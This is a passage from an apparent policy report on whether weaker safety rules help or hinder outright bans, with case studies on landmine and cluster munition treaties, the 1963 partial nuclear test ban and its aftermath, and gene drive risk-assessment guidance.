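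Australia also proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, but no such mine was thought to exist. Another state, which Maslen and Herby do not name, wanted to allow mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". The other delegations rejected this because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

Groves and Bromund (2010) set out the American case in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They cite Defense Department figures that 99.99 per cent of American "smart" mines self-destruct and that the backup works 99.999 per cent of the time, based on proving-ground tests of about 67,000 mines. American aircraft dropped about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, some of them anti-vehicle mines. If all had only just met the protocol's limit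 for anti-personnel mines, about 118 would still have worked after four months. At the Pentagon's rates, the backup alone would leave about one working mine, and the two mechanisms together probably none.

Those rates come from test ranges and may be worse on a battlefield. But if they are roughly right, these mines pose little danger to civilians after a war. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that they do not create "a significant humanitarian hazard". Groves and Bromund also cite a simulation in which an American platoon faced two enemy companies. The attackers lost 94 per cent of their force when mines protected the platoon and 25 per cent without them. But an ICRC study in 1996 and an update in 2004 found no evidence that anti-personnel mines were indispensable or of high military value.

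Senator Patrick Leahy, who supported the ban, argued instead that a treaty based on stigma "cannot have different standards for different nations". If the United States could keep its advanced mines, a poorer army could ask to keep its cheap ones, and governments would be arguing about failure rates again.

Mines became harder to defend, even for states outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch reported in 2006 that only Burma and Russia had actively laid anti-personnel mines in the past year. The United States never joined, but its only known use after the treaty took effect was an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). In 2004 it decided to stop using long-lasting mines anywhere after 2010, which went further than the protocol, since the protocol still allows them inside fenced areas. But the protocol's distinction between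 long-lasting and self-destructing mines gave American officials a position short of a ban, and Groves and Bromund cited it in 2010 as part of the case for not joining the treaty.

### Cluster munitions, where the ban came first

In a 2006 statement, Human Rights Watch called the mine protocol "largely a relic of the past". It objected to governments treating the protocol as a "way-station" towards the ban, because this could justify continued use and production of mines. In the same statement, it asked CCW members to negotiate a new protocol on cluster munitions.

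The members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 of them adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) describes the mine ban as the convention's inspiration. No weak protocol on cluster munitions had come first, but a similar coalition still formed after consensus talks stalled. This suggests that deadlock and a group of states ready to act may have mattered more to the mine ban than the weakness of the 1996 rules.

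The cluster munitions ban also exempts weapons that meet a high enough technical standard, an exemption the Oslo negotiators had refused for mines. Its definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than 4 kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The ban includes this exemption even though campaigners opposed safety standards as an alternative to a ban.

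In November 2011 CCW members considered a draft protocol, backed by the United States and other states outside the ban, that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones could have remained in use if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device, or if no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets failed to explode. States could have delayed meeting these conditions for up to 12 years.

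The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group, opposed the draft, and the ICRC criticised it. They argued that governments had never followed a humanitarian ban with a weaker treaty on the same weapon, and that the draft would give legal cover to weapons most states had renounced. States in the 2008 convention had also promised to discourage others from using cluster munitions, which was hard to reconcile with a treaty authorising their use. On the last day, fifty states declared the draft unacceptable, and the conference ended without a protocol.

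American officials replied that states outside the ban held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions. They said the protocol would have immediately prohibited more than two million American weapons, containing over 100 million bomblets. After the protocol failed, the largest producers still had to follow the general laws of war and had some duties to clean up unexploded weapons, but no treaty restricted which cluster munitions they could use.

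This reply is strong if the big producers were almost certain not to join the ban. By the formula earlier in this report, almost any safeguard that works is then worth having, unless it makes things worse elsewhere. None of the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel has joined the ban since 2011. Voluntary limits also proved easy to drop. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above 1 per cent, but it abandoned the deadline in 2017.

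But the draft might have achieved less than its supporters claimed. It could not have taken effect before 2012, so a 12-year postponement would have lasted until at least 2024. Russia's heavy use of cluster munitions in Ukraine from 2022 and American deliveries there in 2023 would have fallen within that period. Much of the immediate gain would have come from old weapons, which armies had the least reason to keep. Campaigners also feared that the protocol would make the ban less attractive to undecided governments, but this is harder to check because the protocol was never adopted.

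### Five European states leave the mine ban

The 1996 mine protocol became important again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Other members expressed "regret" at their meeting in December 2025, and five Latin American and Pacific governments thought that wording too weak.

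| Country | Joined 1996 protocol | Joined mine ban | Gave notice of leaving ban | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | April 2000 | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | August 2002 | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | June 1998 | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | April 1998 | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
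| Poland | October 2003 | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the ban still had 162 members in December 2026 and that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The treaty has therefore achieved a great deal that these exits do not reverse.

Finland's notice, published in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), refers to a worse security situation and the need to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare". According to the Finnish government's bill for the decision, *HE 56/2025 vp* (2025), Finland had 1,029,763 banned mines when it prepared to join, and it destroyed its stock between 2012 and 2015, keeping some for training. It spent about 200 million euros on replacements, including anti-tank mines, night-vision equipment and drones. The bill calls those purchases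 successful but says they could not fully replace a weapon that works without anyone firing it, frightens attackers and denies them an area for a long time. The government's 2012 security review had described the threat of large-scale military force as small, but by 2024 the government wanted to be able to fight a large war for years.

A second reason is the treaty's withdrawal clause. A state can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality* that Ukraine's position helps explain why the Baltic states, Finland and Poland left while they were still at peace. Ukraine could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

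To protect the ban, the negotiators in Oslo had refused a wartime exception, and the strict exit clause served the same purpose. Together, the lack of an exception and the exit clause gave a government that expected an invasion a reason to leave the treaty before the war started. A wartime exception might have kept the five countries in the treaty, but it would have let them lay mines in exactly the situation they wanted them for.

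Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland have made plans to produce mines again since the exits. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that the plan would endanger civilians. One million mines would roughly restore the stock Finland once held. The five governments say the mines are for defence, and the Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines along their border defences only if fighting starts.

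### Whether the 1996 protocol still binds the states that left

The 1996 protocol is a separate treaty, so it still binds a country that leaves the ban unless that country also leaves the protocol. The UN list of July 2025 still included all five countries, although the Baltic states had already given notice that they were leaving the ban. Under the ban's own withdrawal clause, leaving does not affect a country's duties under other international law. *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, confirms that the country will continue to meet its other obligations.

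New mines in these countries must therefore be detectable. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must self-destruct, and so must hand-laid mines outside fenced and guarded fields. Without the protocol, only the general laws of war would bind the five, and these set no maximum failure rate or minimum metal content.

The rules give the least protection in the war these governments are preparing for. The protocol still allows long-lasting mines in fenced minefields, which suit a belt of border defences. If an invading army takes the ground, the duty to maintain the fence passes from the defender to the invader, which must meet it as far as it can. Russia joined the protocol in 2005, but the rules have not prevented mass mining in Ukraine, where Delval and Rogers say Russian forces rely mainly on large, scattered minefields.

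The protocol may also have made it easier to leave the ban. Seed Daily quotes President Alexander Stubb as saying that Finland is committed to its obligations on "the responsible use of mines". That promise is convincing only if rules for responsible use exist. The Finnish bill also has a section on other treaties that restrict mines. But Finland's formal notice does not mention the protocol, and its stated reasons are worsening security and the need to prepare for a long, large war. Finland would very likely have left even without the protocol.

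Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions ban supports that view. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) reports that the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, before Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the mine ban. Lithuanian officials wanted to deter invasion and work more easily with allies that use cluster munitions. They also cited improvements in the technology and the failure of other states to join the ban. The 2011 draft of a weaker protocol on cluster munitions had failed, so Lithuania left without one to fall back on. It is bound by a treaty that limits which mines it may use, but no treaty limits its choice of cluster munitions.

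Governments can also use safety standards to expand the use of a weapon. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped a Biden administration policy that had restricted mines more tightly. Commanders may now decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time, anywhere in the world. The new policy still relies on the distinction between long-lasting and self-destructing mines that the 1996 protocol wrote into law, but uses it to permit mines in more places.

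## How a partial nuclear test ban removed the most visible harm

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had turned the public against testing, so the case against testing lost much of its evidence. The three countries then tested underground for more than 25 years. Mines, by contrast, kept maiming people while governments argued about them, so the evidence for banning them remained.

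### Fallout turns the public against testing

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere, nearly 40 a year, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The most notorious was the American "Bravo" test in the Pacific in 1954. It had a force of 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly twice what the testers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them.

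The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health. But its internal studies raised questions, especially about food contaminated with strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. A 2001 study by US health agencies tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American deaths.

Campaigners wanted all testing to stop. The best-known group in the United States was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, also supported a test ban. Foreign opinion worried President Eisenhower, who complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

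Campaigners objected that nuclear tests poisoned people and drove the arms race. Fallout was easier to explain, especially to parents worried about contaminated milk. But a ban on tests in the open air would largely solve the fallout problem without slowing the arms race, so much of the public support for a full ban depended on a harm that a partial ban could remove.

### How many inspections each side would accept

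In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then suspended testing, and on 31 October 1958 they opened talks on a permanent ban.

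The talks stalled on underground tests, which shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In January 1959 it announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes in the Soviet Union than expected would be indistinguishable from tests. The air force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred there, but the figures were so secret that nobody found the error for years.

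Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, raised another worry when he showed that a bomb set off in a huge cavity would produce a much weaker signal. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could look like one of half a kiloton, but hiding even 10 kilotons would have required a hole of about a million cubic metres.

The argument came down to how many inspections a year each side would accept on Soviet territory.

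| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 (Kennedy had privately authorised 5) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | 0 |

Early in 1963 the real gap was therefore two or three inspections a year. It was harder to close than it looks, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. In March Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection and that Western scientists wanted inspections to bring in spies. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into the Soviet Union.

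### A weaker treaty proposed by a supporter of testing

In January 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted testing to continue, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground until the powers had worked out how to check compliance. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called this politically impossible because Moscow could walk out of the talks and leave Washington with the blame. Two months later the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that any permitted testing would be a loophole for countries seeking their first bomb.

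Eisenhower nevertheless offered a ban on atmospheric tests that April, and Khrushchev rejected it, saying he wanted a full ban. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. President John F. Kennedy and Macmillan again proposed an atmospheric ban, without inspections, and Khrushchev again refused.

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two draft treaties at once, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning all but underground tests. American officials preferred a full ban and called the second draft their "fall-back position", so the offer is closer to fallback guidance than the landmine rules were. It also resembles the carbon tax experiments in which people could choose between a strong measure and a weak one, except that the Soviet Union rejected both.

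Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer of 1963, after Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, had been meeting Khrushchev secretly to help the governments past the inspection dispute, and some of Cousins's language went into the speech. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which would let him agree to a treaty without admitting any inspectors. When the American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow two weeks later and raised a full ban, he withdrew everything he had offered on inspections.

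The negotiators finished in ten days, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Underground tests of any number and size remained legal, as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in return

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and officials believed that opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would sink it. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that the United States could keep its lead only by testing "in all environments". In August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which they called safeguards:

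1. an aggressive programme of underground tests;
2. well-maintained weapons laboratories that would keep improving the technology;
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it;
4. better equipment for detecting other countries' nuclear activities.

The first three conditions protected the weapons programme from the treaty, unlike safeguards in the usual sense, which protect people from a dangerous activity. Keeping ships, aircraft and Pacific test sites ready under the third condition cost between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars before Congress ended the arrangement in 1993.

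The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it would have failed if fifteen senators had changed sides. The Atomic Energy Commission had drawn up plans to keep its laboratories and test sites ready under any test ban, so a full ban would also have come with costly promises to the armed forces. But a full ban could not have met the first condition set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, continued underground testing, and they would probably have opposed a treaty without it.

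### How much testing followed

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published yearly counts of nuclear tests. The table averages them.

| Years | American tests per year | Soviet tests per year | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–58 | 27 | 13 | Mostly above ground |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | Moratorium |
| 1961–62 | 53 | 69 | Soviet tests almost all above ground, American tests both above and below |
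| 1964–70 | 45 | 16 | Underground |
| 1971–80 | 21 | 24 | Underground |
| 1981–90 | 15 | 15 | Underground |

Between 1964 and 1992 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out nearly 1,200 tests, about twice as many as in all the years before. The treaty did end the burst of testing in 1961 and 1962, when both countries were trying new designs during a crisis over Berlin. But in the rest of the 1960s both tested more often than they had in the mid-1950s, although underground tests cost more. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

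The treaty did far more to reduce fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign, and together they exploded 73 more weapons in the atmosphere by 1980, fewer than the Soviet Union alone had in 1962.

The treaty did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, though stopping it had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a test ban. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. India, which had joined the treaty, tested underground in 1974, using the kind of loophole Macmillan had warned about.

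### What happened to the public pressure

Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, conclude that the treaty unexpectedly weakened pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Both wrote for the Arms Control Association, which supports a full ban, so they had no wish to belittle the campaign. On the other side, the Joint Chiefs had raised a similar concern, that "euphoria" over the treaty would make the public less vigilant about the Soviet Union.

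The historian Paul Boyer traced American attitudes to nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980 in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. By the mid-1960s 16 per cent did, and the subject then dropped out of the surveys. Press coverage declined, and activists moved to other causes. SANE, which had grown out of concern about fallout, organised a large march in Washington against the Vietnam War in November 1965.

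The treaty was only part of the reason for the fall. Boyer also pointed to the Vietnam War, the appeal of peaceful nuclear power and the reassuring theory that each side's weapons deterred the other. The first survey was taken four years before the treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 happened in between. The surveys also asked about nuclear war, which the treaty did little to prevent, so some of the fall must reflect relief that the superpowers were talking again.

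Later protests suggest that visible harm mattered. In February 1989 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests, and within weeks a mass movement formed that helped close the site in 1991. But people also protested without such leaks. In the early 1980s hundreds of thousands of Americans joined a campaign to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, mainly because they feared war.

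### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, had suggested a limit of 100 or 150 kilotons in a 1959 letter to McCone. According to a summary in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty stalled in the US Senate, which was still arguing about Soviet cheating in the Reagan years. It took effect only in 1990, although both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976.

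Critics objected that the treaty licensed every test below the limit. The limit was high enough for the laboratories to continue most of their work, and the two countries together conducted about 45 tests a year from 1971 to 1975 and 44 a year from 1976 to 1980. The limit did not reduce the number of tests, but there is no sign that it increased it.

The 1974 treaty gave governments little new permission to test, because the 1963 treaty already allowed underground tests of any size. It probably hurt the campaign for a full ban politically, by letting both governments report progress on testing without stopping any of the smaller tests. It also set off years of quarrelling over whether Soviet tests were slightly too big. A ban on all tests would have avoided that dispute but raised the harder problem of detecting very small tests.

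### The full ban of 1996

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and formal talks on a full ban began in Geneva in January 1994. India blocked agreement there, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions and provides for the on-site inspections that the 1963 negotiators could not agree on.

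The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Still, the five countries that earlier treaties recognized as nuclear weapon states have announced no test since 1996, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested in this century.

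### Did the partial ban cost three decades?

On one account, the 1963 treaty removed the grievance that had led governments to negotiate, and so delayed a full ban by as much as 33 years. What followed the treaty fits this account. Public concern fell, underground tests became routine, and the military had won a promise of vigorous testing in exchange for its support. A government facing angry parents in 1965 would have had more reason to compromise on a few inspections than one facing a public that thought the problem was solved.

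On the other account, no full ban was available in 1963. According to declassified documents, Kennedy was ready to go down to five inspections, and the Soviet Union never offered more than three. The physicist Hans Bethe told the State Department in 1958 that the British might settle for less than the Americans. But even a deal at four would have needed agreement on how inspections worked, and then the votes of senators who were demanding an ironclad system. The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, coming mostly from what Soviet officials told Western diplomats and from Khrushchev's memoirs. Still, his refusal in July 1963 to accept even one inspection matches his private remarks in March.

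Those documents are good evidence that the partial ban did not displace a full ban that year. They are much weaker evidence about the years that followed, when it is more plausible that the partial ban delayed a full one. Project VELA, an American research programme on detecting tests, had already found by 1962 that Soviet territory produced fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than Washington had thought. Continued protest might have made governments act on such findings sooner. It might equally have failed, as it had between 1958 and 1963, when fallout was at its worst and the talks still did not produce a full ban.

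Campaigners could have kept fallout as an argument for a full ban only if the superpowers, which set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, had kept producing it. People who disagree about the 1963 treaty are often counting different harms. If the harm is fallout from the three signatories, the treaty removed nearly all of it, so r in the formula for fallback guidance was close to 1, and the treaty was worth having even if it ended all hope of a full ban. If the harm is the arms race, r was close to zero and any lost chance of a full ban was a net loss.

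The partial ban also helped later efforts to ban all tests. Its preamble committed the three powers to seek an end to all tests, and in 1991 other members used its amendment procedure to hold a conference on turning it into a full ban, which the United States opposed. The 1996 treaty's exit clause closely follows the wording negotiated in Moscow. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), it lets a country leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Money spent to meet the Chiefs' fourth condition improved detection, which made a full ban easier to check.

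These links make it unlikely that the partial ban led nowhere. But the end of the Cold War probably did more than any of them to make the 1996 treaty possible, so the links are weak evidence that the 1963 treaty brought a full ban closer. The most defensible estimate is that the partial ban did little harm to the prospects for a full ban in 1963, did some harm in the later 1960s that nobody can measure, and prevented a great deal of fallout.

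### Threats to resume testing since October 2025

At the end of October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Officials have since tied the order to alleged secret tests by Russia and China, which both countries deny. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a UN disarmament meeting that the president was referring to explosive tests that broke the two countries' own moratoria (Schneider 2026, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*). In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

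The dispute concerns a problem that negotiators could not solve in 1963, how to verify a ban on underground tests. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that American officials say China carried out a test in June 2020 and muffled it, using the method Latter described in 1959. In Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball calls the seismic data inconclusive and notes that nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the 1996 treaty takes effect. Washington is meanwhile looking for other ways to check for tests. In September the NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small tests (NNSA 2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, report that the administration is pressing for the two countries to visit each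 other's nuclear sites.

Russia says it will not be the first to resume nuclear testing. Its foreign ministry repeated in September that the country still observes the moratorium of 1990, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия соблюдает мораторий на ядерные испытания, заявил МИД* (2026). In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said Moscow would respond if the United States resumed testing, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for formal nuclear arms control talks with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The United States had still not carried out an explosive test.

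The 1963 treaty remains in force, just as the 1996 mine protocol still binds the countries that left the mine ban. American officials are not threatening to break the treaty. Yeaw said in February that testing on an equal basis would not mean going back to huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. That assurance protects people from fallout. It also makes a return to underground testing sound moderate, especially when the public remembers the mushroom clouds and has largely forgotten the nearly 1,200 tests that came after them.

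## Gene drive guidance and the failed calls for a moratorium

Nobody has yet released a gene drive organism into the wild, so opponents can't point to actual harm the way campaigners against nuclear testing pointed to contaminated milk. Both sides argue from predictions, so official guidance on how to make those predictions matters a good deal to the campaign for a moratorium. Critics of gene drives, including some who wanted releases halted, helped write the guidance, so it is closer to fallback guidance than the landmine rules were.

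### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one, at random, to each offspring. An engineered gene drive raises its own odds of being passed on. It typically consists of a gene for a DNA-cutting enzyme and a short guide that directs the enzyme to the matching place on the partner chromosome. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the break by copying in the drive. Nearly all of the animal's eggs or sperm then carry the drive, even though the animal inherited only one copy. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of offspring inherit the trait.

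Suppose a drive passes to 95 per cent of offspring, does its carriers no harm and starts as 1 per cent of the gene copies in a population that mates at random. If its share in one generation is q, its share in the next is q² + 1.9q(1 − q). After ten generations the drive makes up about 99 per cent of the copies, whereas an ordinary gene would still be at about 1 per cent. Real drives spread less smoothly, partly because some animals have mutations that stop the drive's enzyme from cutting their DNA.

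The main intended use of gene drives is to fight malaria, either by shrinking mosquito populations or by making mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite. But a drive that can spread through a region from a few thousand mosquitoes can also spread from a field trial, and no one knows how to recall it.

### Conditions in place of a moratorium

Governments have argued about gene drives mainly under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, and its Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms. When they rejected a moratorium in Cancún in 2016, developers were relieved. Andrea Crisanti, a parasitologist at Imperial College London who works on drives against malaria, told Scientific American that a moratorium "would have been a disaster for developing the technology". Crisanti and others had feared that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests.

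At the same conference, governments also blocked new guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives and closed the expert group that could have written it, according to Ricarda Steinbrecher of the Federation of German Scientists, quoted in GMWatch's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016). Steinbrecher called such guidance "very much needed". ETC Group, a campaign organisation that described gene drives as a "genetic extinction technology", considered the loss a step backwards in safety oversight.

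So in 2016, critics of gene drives wanted guidance and governments refused it. This is some evidence that opponents of a moratorium did not see guidance as an easy way to prevent one, since they had a good opportunity to approve some. It is only suggestive, because the governments that blocked the guidance may not have been the ones that blocked the moratorium. Countries that export modified crops may also have worried that strict guidance for gene drives would later be applied to their own products.

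Governments met again in Egypt in November 2018 and agreed on conditions for releasing gene drive organisms. Their decision calls on them to consider a release only after a scientifically sound assessment of that case, and with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected must also have been sought or obtained. Sirinathsinghji (2026) points out in *Driving Harm, Reversing Precaution?*, a critique published by Third World Network, that the conditions cover experimental as well as commercial releases.

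Both sides could claim the outcome as a win. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) presented it as the rejection of a "moratorium-like decision". Grens, in *No Ban on Gene Drives*, described some restrictions but no total suspension, and noted mixed interpretations. Critics gained a rule that applied even to small trials and mentioned consent. Developers got a list of steps to take before a release, and phrases such as "where appropriate" left each government a lot of room to decide how much to require.

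In 2018, governments adopted a rule on gene drives that was weaker than the moratorium under discussion. The gene drive guidance cannot have caused this, because it did not yet exist. Governments recognised in the same decision that specific guidance might be useful, so the guidance resulted from the moratorium's defeat.

The guidance changed what the 2018 conditions meant in practice. If nobody agrees what a sound risk assessment of a gene drive looks like, a cautious government can say that no developer has produced one, and the condition works almost like a halt. Once there is a recognised method, a developer can follow it and say that it has met the condition.

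### The expert group and the mosquito section

An expert group under the Cartagena Protocol concluded in 2020 that gene drives needed further guidance. The genetic engineering of a modified crop is finished before the seed leaves the laboratory, but a gene drive keeps editing DNA in every generation after release. Critics describe this as moving the laboratory to the field. Errors can accumulate in the wild population, and the group worried about effects on later generations.

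Two years later governments set up a new group to write the guidance and asked it to concentrate on mosquitoes, which they presumed were the most advanced application. The guidance has two main parts, a general method for any gene drive organism and a set of boxes on risks specific to mosquitoes.

According to Sirinathsinghji, civil society members complained during the work that one of the experts had a conflict of interest. The expert, who came from an academic institution, was affiliated with one of the world's leading gene drive projects and had not disclosed this. The same expert had a lead role in the first draft of the mosquito section and was the only member to give the others a presentation on the method the guidance eventually adopted.

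As a result of the complaint, a new co-lead, nominated by a government, substantially changed the mosquito section. It now covers more risks and uncertainties, including the possibility that the malaria parasite becomes more harmful, that resistance evolves, or that the drive disrupts ordinary mosquito control. The episode also led in part to changes in the form on which experts declare their interests.

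The group also rejected some of the developers' proposals, including one to treat every mosquito species that interbreeds with the main malaria carriers as a "target" of the drive. Under that definition, the drive's spread into a related species that does not carry malaria would no longer count as a harm. But the published guidance refers readers to a 2023 paper by developers that takes this approach.

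The group adopted the general method over the critics' objections, although its members disagreed about whether it was suitable. Governments did not take up civil society's calls for an independent review. Several of the more cautious points apply only to mosquitoes, so they may be left out if someone adapts the guidance for mice or crop pests.

This account comes from one side of the dispute, since Third World Network's own nominee sat in the group. The new disclosure rules have at least made members' interests easier to see. When a later expert group on synthetic biology met in 2026, one member declared being an inventor on an active patent related to gene drives. The treaty's secretariat judged that none of the declared interests would prevent members from taking part objectively (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026).

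### The argument over "pathways to harm"

The method critics opposed is called "pathways to harm". Assessors decide what they want to protect, such as a species of butterfly. They then write down the chain of events through which a release could harm it and look for evidence on each link. If they can show that one link is highly unlikely, they can treat the whole pathway as equally unlikely and stop assessing it.

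This is correct as a statement about probability, because a chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely link. Sirinathsinghji objects that it leaves out how bad the outcome would be. Earlier guidance under the Cartagena Protocol treated likelihood and severity separately, so an unlikely event with grave consequences could still rate as a high risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 units has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10 units, but it may be much worse if the loss is permanent.

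A drive's ability to spread also makes the word "unlikely" ambiguous. If the chance that a drive crosses into another species is one in a million per mating, the chance that it crosses at least once in three million matings is about 95 per cent. Assessors can avoid confusing the two by defining each link for the whole population over the whole period, so the problem lies partly in how people will apply the method.

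A second objection is that assessors test only for the harms they have thought of. Sirinathsinghji gives the example of Bt toxins, insect-killing proteins that some modified crops produce. In 2006 Alan Raybould, an early advocate of the method, argued that assessors could discount harm to beetles from a toxin aimed at moths and butterflies because of how the toxin was thought to work. Later research linked such toxins to harm in beetles. By 2013 researchers had reportedly tested only 17 per cent of this family of toxins on species from more than one or two orders of insects.

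Raybould's case for the method is better than this example suggests. He and Macdonald argued in 2018 that an open-ended search for differences between a modified organism and an ordinary one turns up trivial results that mislead policymakers. Assessors who compare 200 traits and count anything significant at the 5 per cent level should expect about ten differences by chance alone. Collecting all that data also costs money, which Raybould thought kept small companies and public institutions out of the market. Missing a few rare effects in return for fewer false alarms may be reasonable for a crop that farmers can stop planting, but it looks much less reasonable for an organism that spreads by itself and can't be recalled.

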